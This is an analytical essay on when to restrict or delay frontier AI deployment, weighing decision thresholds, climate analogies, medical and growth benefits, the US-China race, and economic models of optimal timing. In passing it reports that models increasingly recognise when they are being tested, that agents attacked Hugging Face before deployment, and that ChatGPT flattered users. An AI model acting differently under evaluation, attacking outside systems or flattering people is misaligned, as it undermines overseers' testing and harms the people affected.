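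Let p be the probability that the system is harmful. Let F be society's loss from restricting a harmless system (a false alarm), and M its loss from allowing a harmful one (a miss), each compared with making the right decision. Suppose for now that tests reveal nothing useful.

- If society restricts the system, it makes a mistake only if the system is harmless, so the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × F.
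- If society allows the system, it makes a mistake only if the system is harmful, so the expected cost of a mistake is p × M.
- Restricting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F.
- Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × M gives the rule: restrict when p/(1 − p) is greater than F/M.

Suppose a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, so F/M is 1/20. Restriction pays when p/(1 − p) is more than 1/20, which means when p is more than 1/21, or about 4.8%. A regulator with this ratio should restrict a system that is 95% likely to be harmless. The threshold for other ratios is always 1 divided by (1 + M/F):

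| A miss costs this many times as much as a false alarm | Restrict if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 67% |
| The same | 50% |
| 2 times | 33% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

Although nobody may know p, the chance of harm, people often don't need an exact figure. Sunstein suggests a break-even analysis when people can agree on a range. Suppose they agree that p is between 1% and 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, they should restrict deployment wherever p falls in that range. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls inside the range, so they still have to argue about p.

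"Restrict" also has to refer to a specific measure, because each measure has its own downsides. Two extra weeks of testing would do little damage if the alarm proved false, so even a small chance of harm can justify them. A ten-year ban would need a far larger chance. M, the loss from a miss, is also smaller when a restriction would prevent little of the harm. If rivals would release a similar system anyway, a miss might be only twice as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold would rise to 33%. Unlike maximin, this rule takes into account that a measure may prevent only some of the harm.

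Tests change the result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous and a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm. Each system gets a danger score, and the scores of harmless and dangerous systems form two bell curves of the same width. The better the tests, the further apart the curves are. With Kaivanto's formula for the best cutoff, one gets these results:

| Distance between the average scores, in standard deviations | Harmless systems restricted | Dangerous systems allowed |
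|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (tests reveal almost nothing) | Almost all | Almost none |
| 1 | 62% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 8% |
| 3 | 11% | 4% |

When tests are poor, the regulator should restrict almost every system, whatever its score. Kaivanto argues that the weak precautionary principle amounts to this rule, and that its counterpart, the weak innovation principle, applies when a false alarm would be so much worse than a missed danger that the regulator should allow the system whatever its score. In cases between the two, it is best to wait and monitor. Companies that dislike restrictions therefore have a good reason to improve the tests. However, tests may be getting less reliable, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

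### Who sets the ratio

Suppose two people agree that a frontier model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. One thinks mainly of the patients whom AI could save, judges a disaster to be twice as bad as a needless delay, and would slow deployment only if the chance were above 33%. The other thinks of extinction, judges a disaster to be 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, and would slow deployment if the chance were above 0.1%. More research on the probability might never resolve their disagreement.

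Some people want to make the cost of extinction infinite, which would set the threshold at zero. Any policy, including restriction, has some tiny chance of contributing to extinction, so a zero threshold leads back to the paralysis Sunstein described. Kaivanto's model requires finite costs, because infinite ones rule out any trade-off and so conflict with standard decision theory. But humanity's survival has no market price, and Kaivanto concedes that opposing interest groups would heavily contest the figures. The problem is worse for general-purpose models, whose uses are so open-ended that Kaivanto doubts anyone can credibly identify their costs. The formula is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for helping officials calculate the right release date.

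For most AI releases, the company decides whether to go ahead, and in doing so sets the ratio of the loss from a miss (releasing a harmful product) to the loss from a false alarm (waiting for no reason). The company loses sales in a false alarm, but other people lose most of the benefits of a good product. They also bear much of the harm from a miss. Suppose, for illustration, that the company bears 2% of the loss from a false alarm and 0.5% of the loss from a miss. Society's ratio of 20 becomes 5 for the company, which would then tolerate a chance of harm of up to 17% instead of 4.8%. If its two shares were equal, it would choose as society would. They can't be equal in a true catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than everything it has.

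Officials can be biased toward caution because the public sees the disasters they allow but rarely the cures they delay. They may therefore exaggerate the harm of allowing something dangerous. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off its two models in June, it published neither a probability of harm nor a ratio comparing the two mistakes, so outsiders could not tell which one it feared more.

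Thierer's default and the Wingspread statement both imply a judgment about how bad a miss (allowing a harmful system) is relative to a false alarm (restricting a safe one), but neither gives a number. If critics must prove harm before anyone restricts a system, false alarms count as the worse mistake, and if companies must prove safety, misses do. A legislature could instead state how much worse it thinks a miss is for each kind of harm, and voters could object if they disagreed. The two sides would still argue about the figure, mainly because they disagree about how much people lose by waiting.

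## Is there a hurry? The comparison with climate policy

Premise 3 is that deploying AI quickly brings no urgent benefit, whereas every year of delay in climate policy does damage. The climate claim is easier to check because scientists have measured the effects of delay.

### Why climate policy can't wait

Much of the carbon dioxide (CO2) that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so the world's temperature depends mostly on the total emitted over time. If emissions stopped tomorrow, the temperature would roughly stop rising, but it wouldn't fall much for a very long time. A country that puts off its cuts for a year leaves later generations with an extra year's CO2.

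The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates in its Emissions Gap Report 2026 that five more years of CO2 emissions at current levels, about 200 billion tonnes, would raise peak warming by around 0.1°C (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). Health Policy Watch reports that human activity has already warmed the world by nearly 1.4°C. UNEP thinks it is too late to keep warming close to 1.5°C. On the best path it assessed, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

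On that path, emissions of all greenhouse gases have to be 45% below their 2025 level by 2035. If countries started in 2025 and cut the same amount each year, they would have to cut 4.5% of the 2025 level annually. If they did nothing until 2030, they would have to cut 9% annually, and the extra CO2 from the five years of delay would still be in the air. Their current pledges, fully carried out, would cut emissions by only 11% to 15% by 2035.

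Undoing the damage later would also be difficult. According to *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), from the Dutch research agency PBL, reversing each 0.1°C of excess warming means removing and permanently storing about five years of current CO2 emissions. Nobody knows whether removal on that scale is possible, and it wouldn't restore a melted ice sheet.

### A test for urgency

The climate example suggests asking whether waiting would destroy a benefit or only postpone it. If an AI proves a theorem next year instead of this year, mathematicians lose only a year's use of the theorem.

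How long the loss lasts also matters. Suppose a new medicine would do one unit of good a year. Delaying it for five years loses 5 units, and from the sixth year on, patients are as well off as if nobody had waited. Now suppose that delaying emissions cuts for five years adds 0.1°C of warming, which does one unit of harm a year for 200 years. That delay loses 200 units. The figures are invented, but the harm from climate delay does continue long after the delay ends.

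The medicine example hides something, though. A patient who dies in the third year gets nothing from a medicine that arrives in the sixth. For that patient waiting destroyed the benefit, even though society as a whole only had to wait for it. Medical delay therefore does irreversible harm, but the harm stops growing when the medicine arrives. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how many lives a delay to advanced AI would lose.)

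Some benefits of AI are lost by waiting. If Anthropic's partners had made their repairs with Mythos a year later, the repairs might have been too late for a hospital that had already been hacked. So premise 3 is false as a universal claim, because at least one frontier model had an urgent use. However, a restricted release was enough for that use.

### Two ways to read the comparison

Waiting on climate policy means continuing to burn coal and oil, while waiting on AI means holding back a new product. The comparison therefore supports different arguments depending on whether one likens deploying AI to burning fossil fuels or to adopting climate policy.

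Deploying AI can be compared to climate policy, since both are large steps whose effects nobody fully foresees. A carbon tax may destroy jobs in places economists didn't expect, and a country that builds nuclear power stations accepts a small chance of a bad accident. Governments can justify going ahead because the alternative does damage every year. The OECD points out that refusing a low-carbon energy source often means using a higher-carbon one, which has dangers of its own. AI companies can't give this reason if nothing gets worse while people wait for the next model, so this version of the comparison depends on premise 3.

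Deploying AI can also be compared to burning coal. Both bring profit to some people and useful things to many, and both expose everyone to a danger. Governments that limited emissions restricted a huge industry before anyone could say exactly how much harm it would do, and critics want them to treat AI companies the same way. On this reading, the urgent need is for rules. The comparison is weak on evidence, because scientists can estimate the warming from a tonne of CO2, but nobody can estimate the danger from one more AI model. Someone who supports climate policy because the science is solid can consistently oppose restrictions on frontier AI, but that is harder for someone who supports it on the Rio principle.

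A critic can accept both readings. The second seems closer to what climate precaution has meant in practice, but the first makes clear that AI companies would have to show that people suffer while they wait.

Neither reading means that a regulator should have refused the technology at the start. The OECD imagines a regulator with today's climate science deciding whether to approve the first steam engine. The regulator might well find the risk of global warming unacceptable and reject the engine, which would have kept humanity in the poverty that industry helped it escape. The OECD suggests that the regulator could instead have run small trials, or allowed the engine and reviewed its effects regularly.

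This is sensible advice for steam, because its effect on the climate took more than a century to become serious. Regular reviews work less well if the danger can appear between two of them, and Amodei is worried about the next 6 to 12 months. Steam also shows why early rules can cost less than late ones, since whole economies depended on coal by the time scientists understood the danger of burning it.

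### Medicine

Medicine offers the strongest humanitarian reason for speed. If AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, as Amodei expects, a year's delay would mean an enormous number of deaths. Researchers have so far measured much smaller benefits, many of them from specialised tools that have little to do with frontier models.

The first four rows of the table come from *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies that compared doctors working with and without AI. The last row is a trial in Kenyan primary care. In every case, the researchers randomly assigned patients or clinicians to the two groups.

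| Task | Participants | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading breast-screening X-rays, Sweden | 105,934 women | 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 |
| Finding growths that can become bowel cancer | 685 patients | Found in 54.8% of patients | 40.4% |
| The same, in a second trial | 1,058 patients | Found in 29.1% of patients | 20.3% |
| Diagnosing written cases, using GPT-4 | 50 doctors | Median score 76% | 74% |
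| Primary care, using GPT-4o | 9,691 patients | Treatment failed in 2.2% | 2.0% |

The Swedish result is the most impressive. AI also cut the work of reading the X-rays by 44%, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common than in the other group. If the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women were found elsewhere too, a country that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 more cancers at screening for each year it adopted the tool sooner. That is a good reason to hurry. But the researchers didn't measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone, so we don't know how many lives earlier adoption would save.

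Slowing frontier models wouldn't delay this benefit, because the software that reads the X-rays is specialised and already exists, but a rule that slowed every medical use of AI would. Critics are therefore wrong that AI as a whole has no urgent uses, and would do better to aim their rules at the most capable models.

The Kenyan trial tested something closer to a chatbot. Penda Health, a chain of clinics, had GPT-4o check clinicians' notes in the background and warn them of possible mistakes. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool made her look again at a child she would otherwise have sent home, and that a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. An earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered 39,849 visits and reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool. However, Penda and OpenAI ran the study themselves, and both wanted the tool to work.

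The randomised trial was more sobering. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 103 clinicians worked with or without the tool, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. ReachMD reports failure rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, too close to show a real difference. Clinicians with the tool did make better decisions and keep better notes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Failures were so rare that a trial of this size could easily miss a true fall from 2.0% to 1.7%. The child's story can be true even though the average result was disappointing.

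In the trial with written cases, GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, far above the doctors who could consult it. Perhaps the doctors asked poor questions or ignored good answers, but nobody tested why. The gap suggests that hospitals might gain a lot by learning to use the models they have. However, both trials used models that are now old, and newer ones might help doctors more, so supporters of faster deployment can reasonably say that the results are out of date.

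Rapid adoption can also hurt patients. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In procedures they did without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared only three months before with three months after, so differences between the patients may explain the drop. In an experiment with 27 radiologists, the share of mammograms the least experienced rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when a supposed AI suggested a wrong answer.

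#### New drugs

The cures Amodei hopes for don't exist yet, and finding them may well require more capable models. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that AI-designed drugs succeeded in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, a promising 80% to 90% of the time or thereabouts. In phase 2, which tests whether the drug works, they succeeded only about 40% of the time, close to the historical norm. AI seems good at designing molecules with drug-like properties but not yet at identifying which biological process to target. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more favourable comparison, with phase 2 success rates of 45% at companies built around AI and 29% across the industry, but the data are limited.

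As of October 2026, American regulators had not approved any drug discovered by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, though people disagree about which drugs count. One of the most advanced candidates is rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* reports that in a small trial, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 mg a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those taking a placebo.

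Finding the drug took about 18 months. The large trial that will show whether it works began recruiting in September 2026 and should have its main results in October 2029 at the earliest, according to Heffernan's article for investors, *AI is finding drugs faster*. Insilico says its AI has cut the early search from 2.5–4 years to 12–18 months. Even if that is right, testing on patients now takes up most of the time needed to develop a drug.

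A one-year delay to frontier models would not hold up rentosertib or any other drug already in trials. But a drug that only the next model could find might arrive a full year later, because each stage has to wait for the one before. The delay would matter less if researchers already had more good candidates than they could test, since a new one would have to wait anyway. People in a hurry for cures could also ask for faster clinical trials, which would help patients whether or not AI development slows.

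### Economic growth

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, sees early signs that AI is raising productivity in some sectors. But the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that projections of AI's effect on the whole economy vary widely. Whether growth passes the urgency test depends on what kind of boost AI gives.

Suppose AI gives the economy a one-time 5% boost in productivity. Delaying it for a year loses one year of that gain, as with the delayed medicine. Now suppose AI permanently raises annual growth from 2% to 3%. After a one-year delay, the economy would be about 1% smaller in every later year than it could have been (1.02/1.03 ≈ 0.99). Like the damage from delaying climate policy, this loss would not go away by itself.

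But a permanent loss can be small. After 30 years the economy would be 2.43 times its present size without the one-year delay and 2.40 times with it. If AI never arrived, the figure would be 1.81. Growth is therefore a very good reason to want AI eventually, but not much of a reason to avoid a one-year delay. Companies might also recover some of the loss by adopting a better model faster once it came out.

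Growth is most urgent for poor people, for whom a little extra income can mean food or medicine. If AI helped them most, the 1% would matter much more. The IEA expects the boost to be concentrated in rich countries and knowledge-intensive services, though it thinks poorer countries would benefit too.

### Using AI to cut emissions

If AI can reduce emissions, deploying it is as urgent as climate policy, because the CO2 that people emit while they wait stays in the air. Of AI's possible benefits, this is the most awkward for someone who uses the climate comparison to argue for slowing AI.

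The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that wide use of existing applications could cut CO2 emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. Better control of heating and cooling can save around 10% of the energy those systems use in some buildings, and better routes and driving can make vehicles 5% to 10% more efficient. AI can also find leaks of methane, another greenhouse gas, so oil and gas companies can repair them sooner. The estimate excludes scientific breakthroughs that AI might bring, such as a much better battery.

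Against this stands the electricity that AI uses. The IEA expects data centres to consume 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, compared with 485 in 2025. Their emissions would reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, a quarter of the possible savings. (Data centres also do a great deal of work that has nothing to do with AI.)

So AI could plausibly save more than it emits, but the savings are small compared with the problem. UNEP's best path requires annual emissions to fall by roughly 26 billion tonnes between 2025 and 2035, and a saving of 1.4 billion tonnes would be about a twentieth of that. The IEA called the potential savings "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change", as quoted in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). Losing the full saving for five years would add 7 billion tonnes of CO2. By UNEP's rule of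 0.1°C for every 200 billion tonnes, that would warm the world by less than 0.004°C.

The savings may not happen anyway. The IEA found "currently no momentum" that would ensure wide adoption, and in its survey of energy companies the largest barrier was a lack of digital skills. Missing data and old equipment are also barriers. If people switch from trains to driverless cars, some of the savings will be lost. The IEA also thinks AI-driven growth could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, while well-documented uses of AI could save about 3%.

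These applications already exist, so slowing frontier models would hardly affect them. A slowdown would matter more if the missing breakthroughs turned out to be more important than everything the IEA counted. A government that wanted AI to cut emissions quickly would train engineers and open up electricity data, and it could do both during a pause in frontier development.

### Staying ahead of China

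Most of AI's benefits so far would still be available after a delay, but a lead over a rival might not be. That is why competition with China is the most serious argument that frontier development is urgent, and why President Trump gave it as his reason for refusing to slow down.

The strongest case for hurrying is that waiting could do irreversible harm. AI has begun to help build better AI, so a small lead may grow into a large one, and a country that falls behind may never catch up, whatever it spends. The best models can break into computer systems and have military uses. If China's government had much better models than anyone else, it could use them against other countries and its own citizens, and perhaps stay in power indefinitely.

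Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it gains from policies that hold them back, but people with no commercial stake share the worry.

Someone can also want their country to stay ahead in AI so that it can slow down. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing AI forward, and almost nothing would stop them. A country with a comfortable lead can use part of it for safety.

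How long the United States can slow deployment without losing its lead over China depends on the size of that lead. China's best models trail American ones by several months or more, according to Brookings. The gap in chips is wider. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times more powerful than the best from China's Huawei, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027, partly because of American export controls. If the lead in models is six months, a three-month safety delay leaves half of it, while a two-year delay by the United States alone would probably eliminate it. Export controls also give the United States a way to keep its lead without rushing to release models.

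The argument applies more to development than to deployment, since a government can use a powerful model that the public has never seen. But slower deployment would reduce the earnings investors expect, and eventually the money for the next model. The IEA writes that data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can pay for themselves and now depends on those expectations. China also stresses putting AI to use in factories, hospitals and schools. If such uses will decide the contest, slowing deployment would matter more, and slowing frontier development less.

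#### Why a race can make everyone less safe

Suppose two countries can each be careful or hasty. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning the race and the world has a 2% chance of catastrophe. If only one is hasty, it wins 80% of the time and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If both are hasty, each is back to a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of catastrophe is 18%. (These numbers are invented.)

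Being hasty raises a country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 8, whatever the other country does. Haste therefore looks worthwhile to a government that considers losing the race more than 8/30, or about 27%, as bad as a catastrophe. If both governments think so, both will be hasty. Each will then have the same chance of winning as if both had been careful, but the risk of catastrophe will be nine times as high, so both will be worse off by their own standards.

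The race between the United States and China gives each country a reason to hurry, but whatever one thinks of the Chinese government, neither country gains anything by hurrying once the other does the same. Hurrying also makes it harder for them to agree on a way out of the race. The United States tried to speed up its own AI companies while using export controls to slow China's, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this rivalry hinders an international safety framework. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* suggests that Washington may have misunderstood what China is trying to do with AI. Washington's fear has some basis, since China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, but wanting to lead in AI isn't the same as racing to build the most dangerous systems.

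How fast a government should go depends mainly on how bad it thinks losing the race would be. In the example, a government that thought a catastrophe ten times as bad as losing should be careful even if its rival is hasty, because its own haste would still add to the danger. If it thought losing almost as bad as a catastrophe, it should hurry unless it could get a reliable agreement. People who worry mainly about extinction and people who worry mainly about Chinese domination can therefore disagree about speed even if they agree on every probability.

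An agreement would help both groups by removing the main reason for haste, but each country would have to be able to check that the other was keeping it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute recommends using the American dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying such limits. This preparation is urgent even if AI itself isn't, because the two countries can't agree to slow down on short notice if nobody has worked out how to check compliance.

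## How long to wait: models of learning, benefit and harm

People who delay a technology give up some of its benefits, and they gain from waiting only if they use the time to learn about the dangers or reduce them. Since 2023, several economists and a philosopher have built mathematical models of this tradeoff for AI. Their recommendations range from launching the most powerful AI almost at once to spreading AI through the economy over nearly 60 years. Most of the difference comes from a few assumptions, which readers can judge without following all the mathematics.

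The oldest idea in these models is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used it to analyse decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Damming a valley can't be undone, but the decision to dam it can wait until next year, when people may know better what the valley is worth. Leaving it alone is therefore worth more than a simple comparison of expected gains suggests, even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

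Later economists applied the idea to business. A company facing an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff should usually want more than a slight expected profit before committing, as Tewari (2026), a venture investor, explains in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*. But waiting has option value only if whoever waits can still choose later. A company that would release its model whatever it learned gains nothing by delaying, and neither does a country whose rival will release the same model anyway.

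### A worked example

Suppose a new AI system will be obsolete in ten years and has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it yields $10 billion a year, or $100 billion in all. If it is dangerous, releasing it causes a one-time loss, L. The developer can release it now or study it for a year first. The study would catch a share d of dangerous systems. If d is 40%, it would prevent the release of four in ten dangerous systems.

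- Releasing now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × L on average.
- Waiting a year is worth 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × (1 − d) × L, because a safe system loses one of its ten years.
- Waiting is therefore better when 0.05 × d × L is greater than 0.95 × 10, which is 9.5.

If L is 200, the left side is 10 × d, so the study would have to catch more than 95% of the dangers. If L is 1,000, the left side is 50 × d, and catching 19% is enough.

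Releasing the system now has a positive expected value in both cases, 85 when L is 200 and 45 when L is 1,000. A developer who looked only at expected value would therefore release it both times. When L is 1,000, that would be a mistake if a year's study could catch even a fifth of the dangers. The rule about false alarms and misses covered only the choice between restricting a system and allowing it, but here the developer can also postpone the choice.

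If the loss is again 1,000 and each year of study catches 40% of the dangers that earlier study missed, the same arithmetic shows how long to wait.

| Year of waiting | Expected loss from hidden dangers at the start | Loss avoided during the year | Benefit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 20 | 9.5 |
| Second | 30 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Third | 18 | 7.2 | 9.5 |

The developer should wait two years and then release the system, although dangers with an expected loss of 18 would still be hidden. Waiting for proof of safety would use up the whole ten years.

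The answer depends almost entirely on d, which nobody has measured for AI. Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause, that the models of the day were too weak to be worth studying, is in effect a claim that d was close to zero. The example also assumes that waiting a year loses a year of benefits. If the ten good years started a year later instead, the developer would give up much less than 9.5, and a far less informative study would justify the delay.

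A developer can also run a pilot, which exposes only a few people to the system and lets the developer learn more than it would from a laboratory study. In Tewari's model, a company chooses among full deployment, a pilot and waiting. Greater uncertainty makes both waiting and piloting more attractive, and a pilot is better than waiting when the skills the company gains from it are worth more than it costs. Faster progress can also be a reason to delay full deployment, since a system installed today may get only some of next year's improvements.

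The model covers only one company's profits and leaves out harm to anyone else, so a government can't use it to decide how fast to let AI spread. But the reasoning about pilots also applies to cases such as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

### When time does the teaching

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known economic case for slow adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The more capable it has become by then, the more damage it does. Only some industries can go back to the old technology after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after finding that students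 learn less with them.

Nobody in the model knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one lowers people's estimate of the risk. Suppose people start out thinking there is a 20% chance of a disaster, and that if one is coming, it will take 20 years on average to happen. By Bayes' rule, they should put the chance at about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. As their estimate falls, more industries should adopt the technology, starting with those where it could do the least harm.

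For their main illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would cost each affected industry between one and five times its output, and that half of the industries using the new technology couldn't switch back to the old one. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the best plan brings it to every industry in about 40 years. If it improves 1.8 points faster, the best plan takes almost 60 years.

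When a disaster would do enough damage, faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A technology that improves faster does more damage if it goes wrong. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, when it will be much better, so a few years' delay now takes away only a small part of the total. If a disaster would cost an industry less than the technology produces there, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

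The figures also depend on the illustration's assumption that the new technology starts out no better or worse than the old one, so nobody gains by switching on the first day. The formula then implies that no industry should switch for roughly 18 years in the slow-growth case and 9 years in the fast one. A technology that was already much better than the old one would justify switching earlier.

A more important assumption is that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many possible misuses before a technology is widespread. They admit that early adoption might teach people more or increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to future work.

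Acemoglu and Lensman's result about companies depends less on how people learn. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too soon, and the industries that adopt it first may not be the ones where it is safest. For example, disinformation could harm democracy while making money for a social media platform. They show that a different tax for each industry could correct this. If that is impractical, a government could keep the technology out of the industries where it could do the most harm until the risk had fallen. Their case for slowing down is therefore strongest for high-risk uses, and a government could act on it without holding back every use of AI.

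### When people learn by using it

The economist Joshua Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion by changing the assumption about learning. In his paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), harm shows up only if people use the technology, and is more likely to do so with wider use.

Suppose a year of full use of a technology brings a benefit of 10, but there is a 10% chance that the technology is harmful and also does 100 of damage a year. In the first year, the expected damage (0.1 × 100) cancels the benefit, but people would also learn for certain whether the technology is harmful. They would stop using it if it were, and otherwise gain 10 in the second year. Since there is a 90% chance that it is harmless, they should use it fully at once, for an average gain of 9 over the two years. Even at a 15% chance of harm, the expected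 gain of 8.5 in the second year outweighs the expected loss of 5 in the first.

Now suppose people can't go back. If they adopt the technology fully and it is harmful, they suffer the damage in the second year too. This reduces the expected gain from full adoption to zero over the two years, the same as refusing the technology. The best plan is to start at half scale, which has an expected gain of 2.25. If no harm appears in the first year, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 5%, and people can then adopt it fully.

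So in Gans's model, irreversibility is what justifies caution, and even then the right response may be to start small instead of waiting. He calls the kind of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume "lab learning", but his own argument depends just as much on the assumption that use reliably reveals harm. Use quickly revealed that ChatGPT had begun to flatter people, but it hasn't revealed how often chatbots make mental illness worse.

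The model, like any argument for learning from experience, doesn't apply to a catastrophe that nobody survives. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, which he considers similar to the harms people feared from earlier computer technology. His argument is persuasive for those harms, provided that people can withdraw a product that turns out badly.

People also learn about AI in ways that neither model describes well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face misbehaved before deployment, but waiting alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. Somebody had to build and run the AI model, and running it had already put outsiders at risk.

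### A cap that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), also economists at MIT, combine both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. A company decides how far to scale up a technology, by building it bigger or deploying it more widely, and can't scale it back down. The company learns as it scales up and as time passes. It may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to everyone else.

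Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it were running the project itself with only the information it has. When new evidence arrives, the regulator recalculates the cap. In Gans's irreversible example, the cap would be half scale in the first year and would rise to full scale only if no harm appeared.

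The company may go more slowly than the cap. If it privately learns something alarming and holds back, society benefits from information the regulator never had. If it always goes as fast as the rules allow, society gets the plan the regulator would have chosen without the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case across all the ways the company might learn and all the degrees of selfishness their model allows.

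They also prove that the moving cap is the only such policy a regulator would still want to follow at every later stage. Under another such policy, a government might promise strict rules and then lose interest in enforcing them once the technology is widespread, and companies that expected this could act on it.

The policy is "robust" because the regulator doesn't need to know what the company knows. It still needs its own estimate of the danger, and if its initial estimate were badly wrong, its cap would be too. It also has to be able to measure how far the company has scaled up and to stop it. The model has only one company, so it leaves out the possibility of a foreign rival overtaking it. The proof supports a flexible cap over a fixed one, but doesn't show where to set it.

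Koh and Sanguanmoo add that moving slowly can give people time both to learn about a danger and to remove it, by writing laws, developing vaccines or making AI safer. Their result still holds if harms become harder to fix as the technology grows.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Unlike these economists, Stanford's Charles Jones deals directly with human extinction. His paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) models an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use. People can stop using it at any time and keep the income they have gained. Jones admits that he made up the risk figures to see what the answer depends on.

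In his model, people should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that is 10. An average American spends about $40,000 a year, and estimates of what people will pay to avoid a risk of death put a year of life at about $250,000, so the ratio today is about 6. As people get richer, extra spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises, and they should stop using AI when it reaches 10.

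How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, each doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness. The ratio then rises so slowly that income has to grow 55-fold before people should stop, which takes 40 years and carries about a one-in-three chance of human extinction. Economists often assume instead that the benefit shrinks faster and that money can only make someone so happy. On one standard version of this assumption, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

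The result is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2%, the growth rate divided by the risk is only 5, which the ratio already exceeds, so people should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Changing a made-up figure from 1% to 2% therefore turns a 33% gamble into a complete refusal, and nobody knows the real figure nearly that precisely.

*What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports that Jones himself was surprised by the one-in-three gamble. Most people probably don't have the preferences behind it. He also points out that very poor people might reasonably accept more risk than rich people, since they have more to gain from growth.

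Jones finds that large risks of extinction could be worth taking if AI greatly reduced deaths from disease. Even infinite wealth is worth only a limited amount to someone who already has enough, but extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way.

Jones's basic model leaves out learning and safety work, so a pause would have no purpose in it. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), written for a general audience, extends the model by adding the possibility of making AI safer during a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had hidden some results, and that pausing was the best choice in some cases after all.

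### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom took up the possibility of longer lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), which appeared in February 2026. He was already well known for warning that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could destroy humanity. He hasn't withdrawn that warning, but he argues in the paper that people alive today might do well to accept a large risk.

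Some critics of AI compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like heart surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will die before long without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day. He responds to the warning that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence by writing that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

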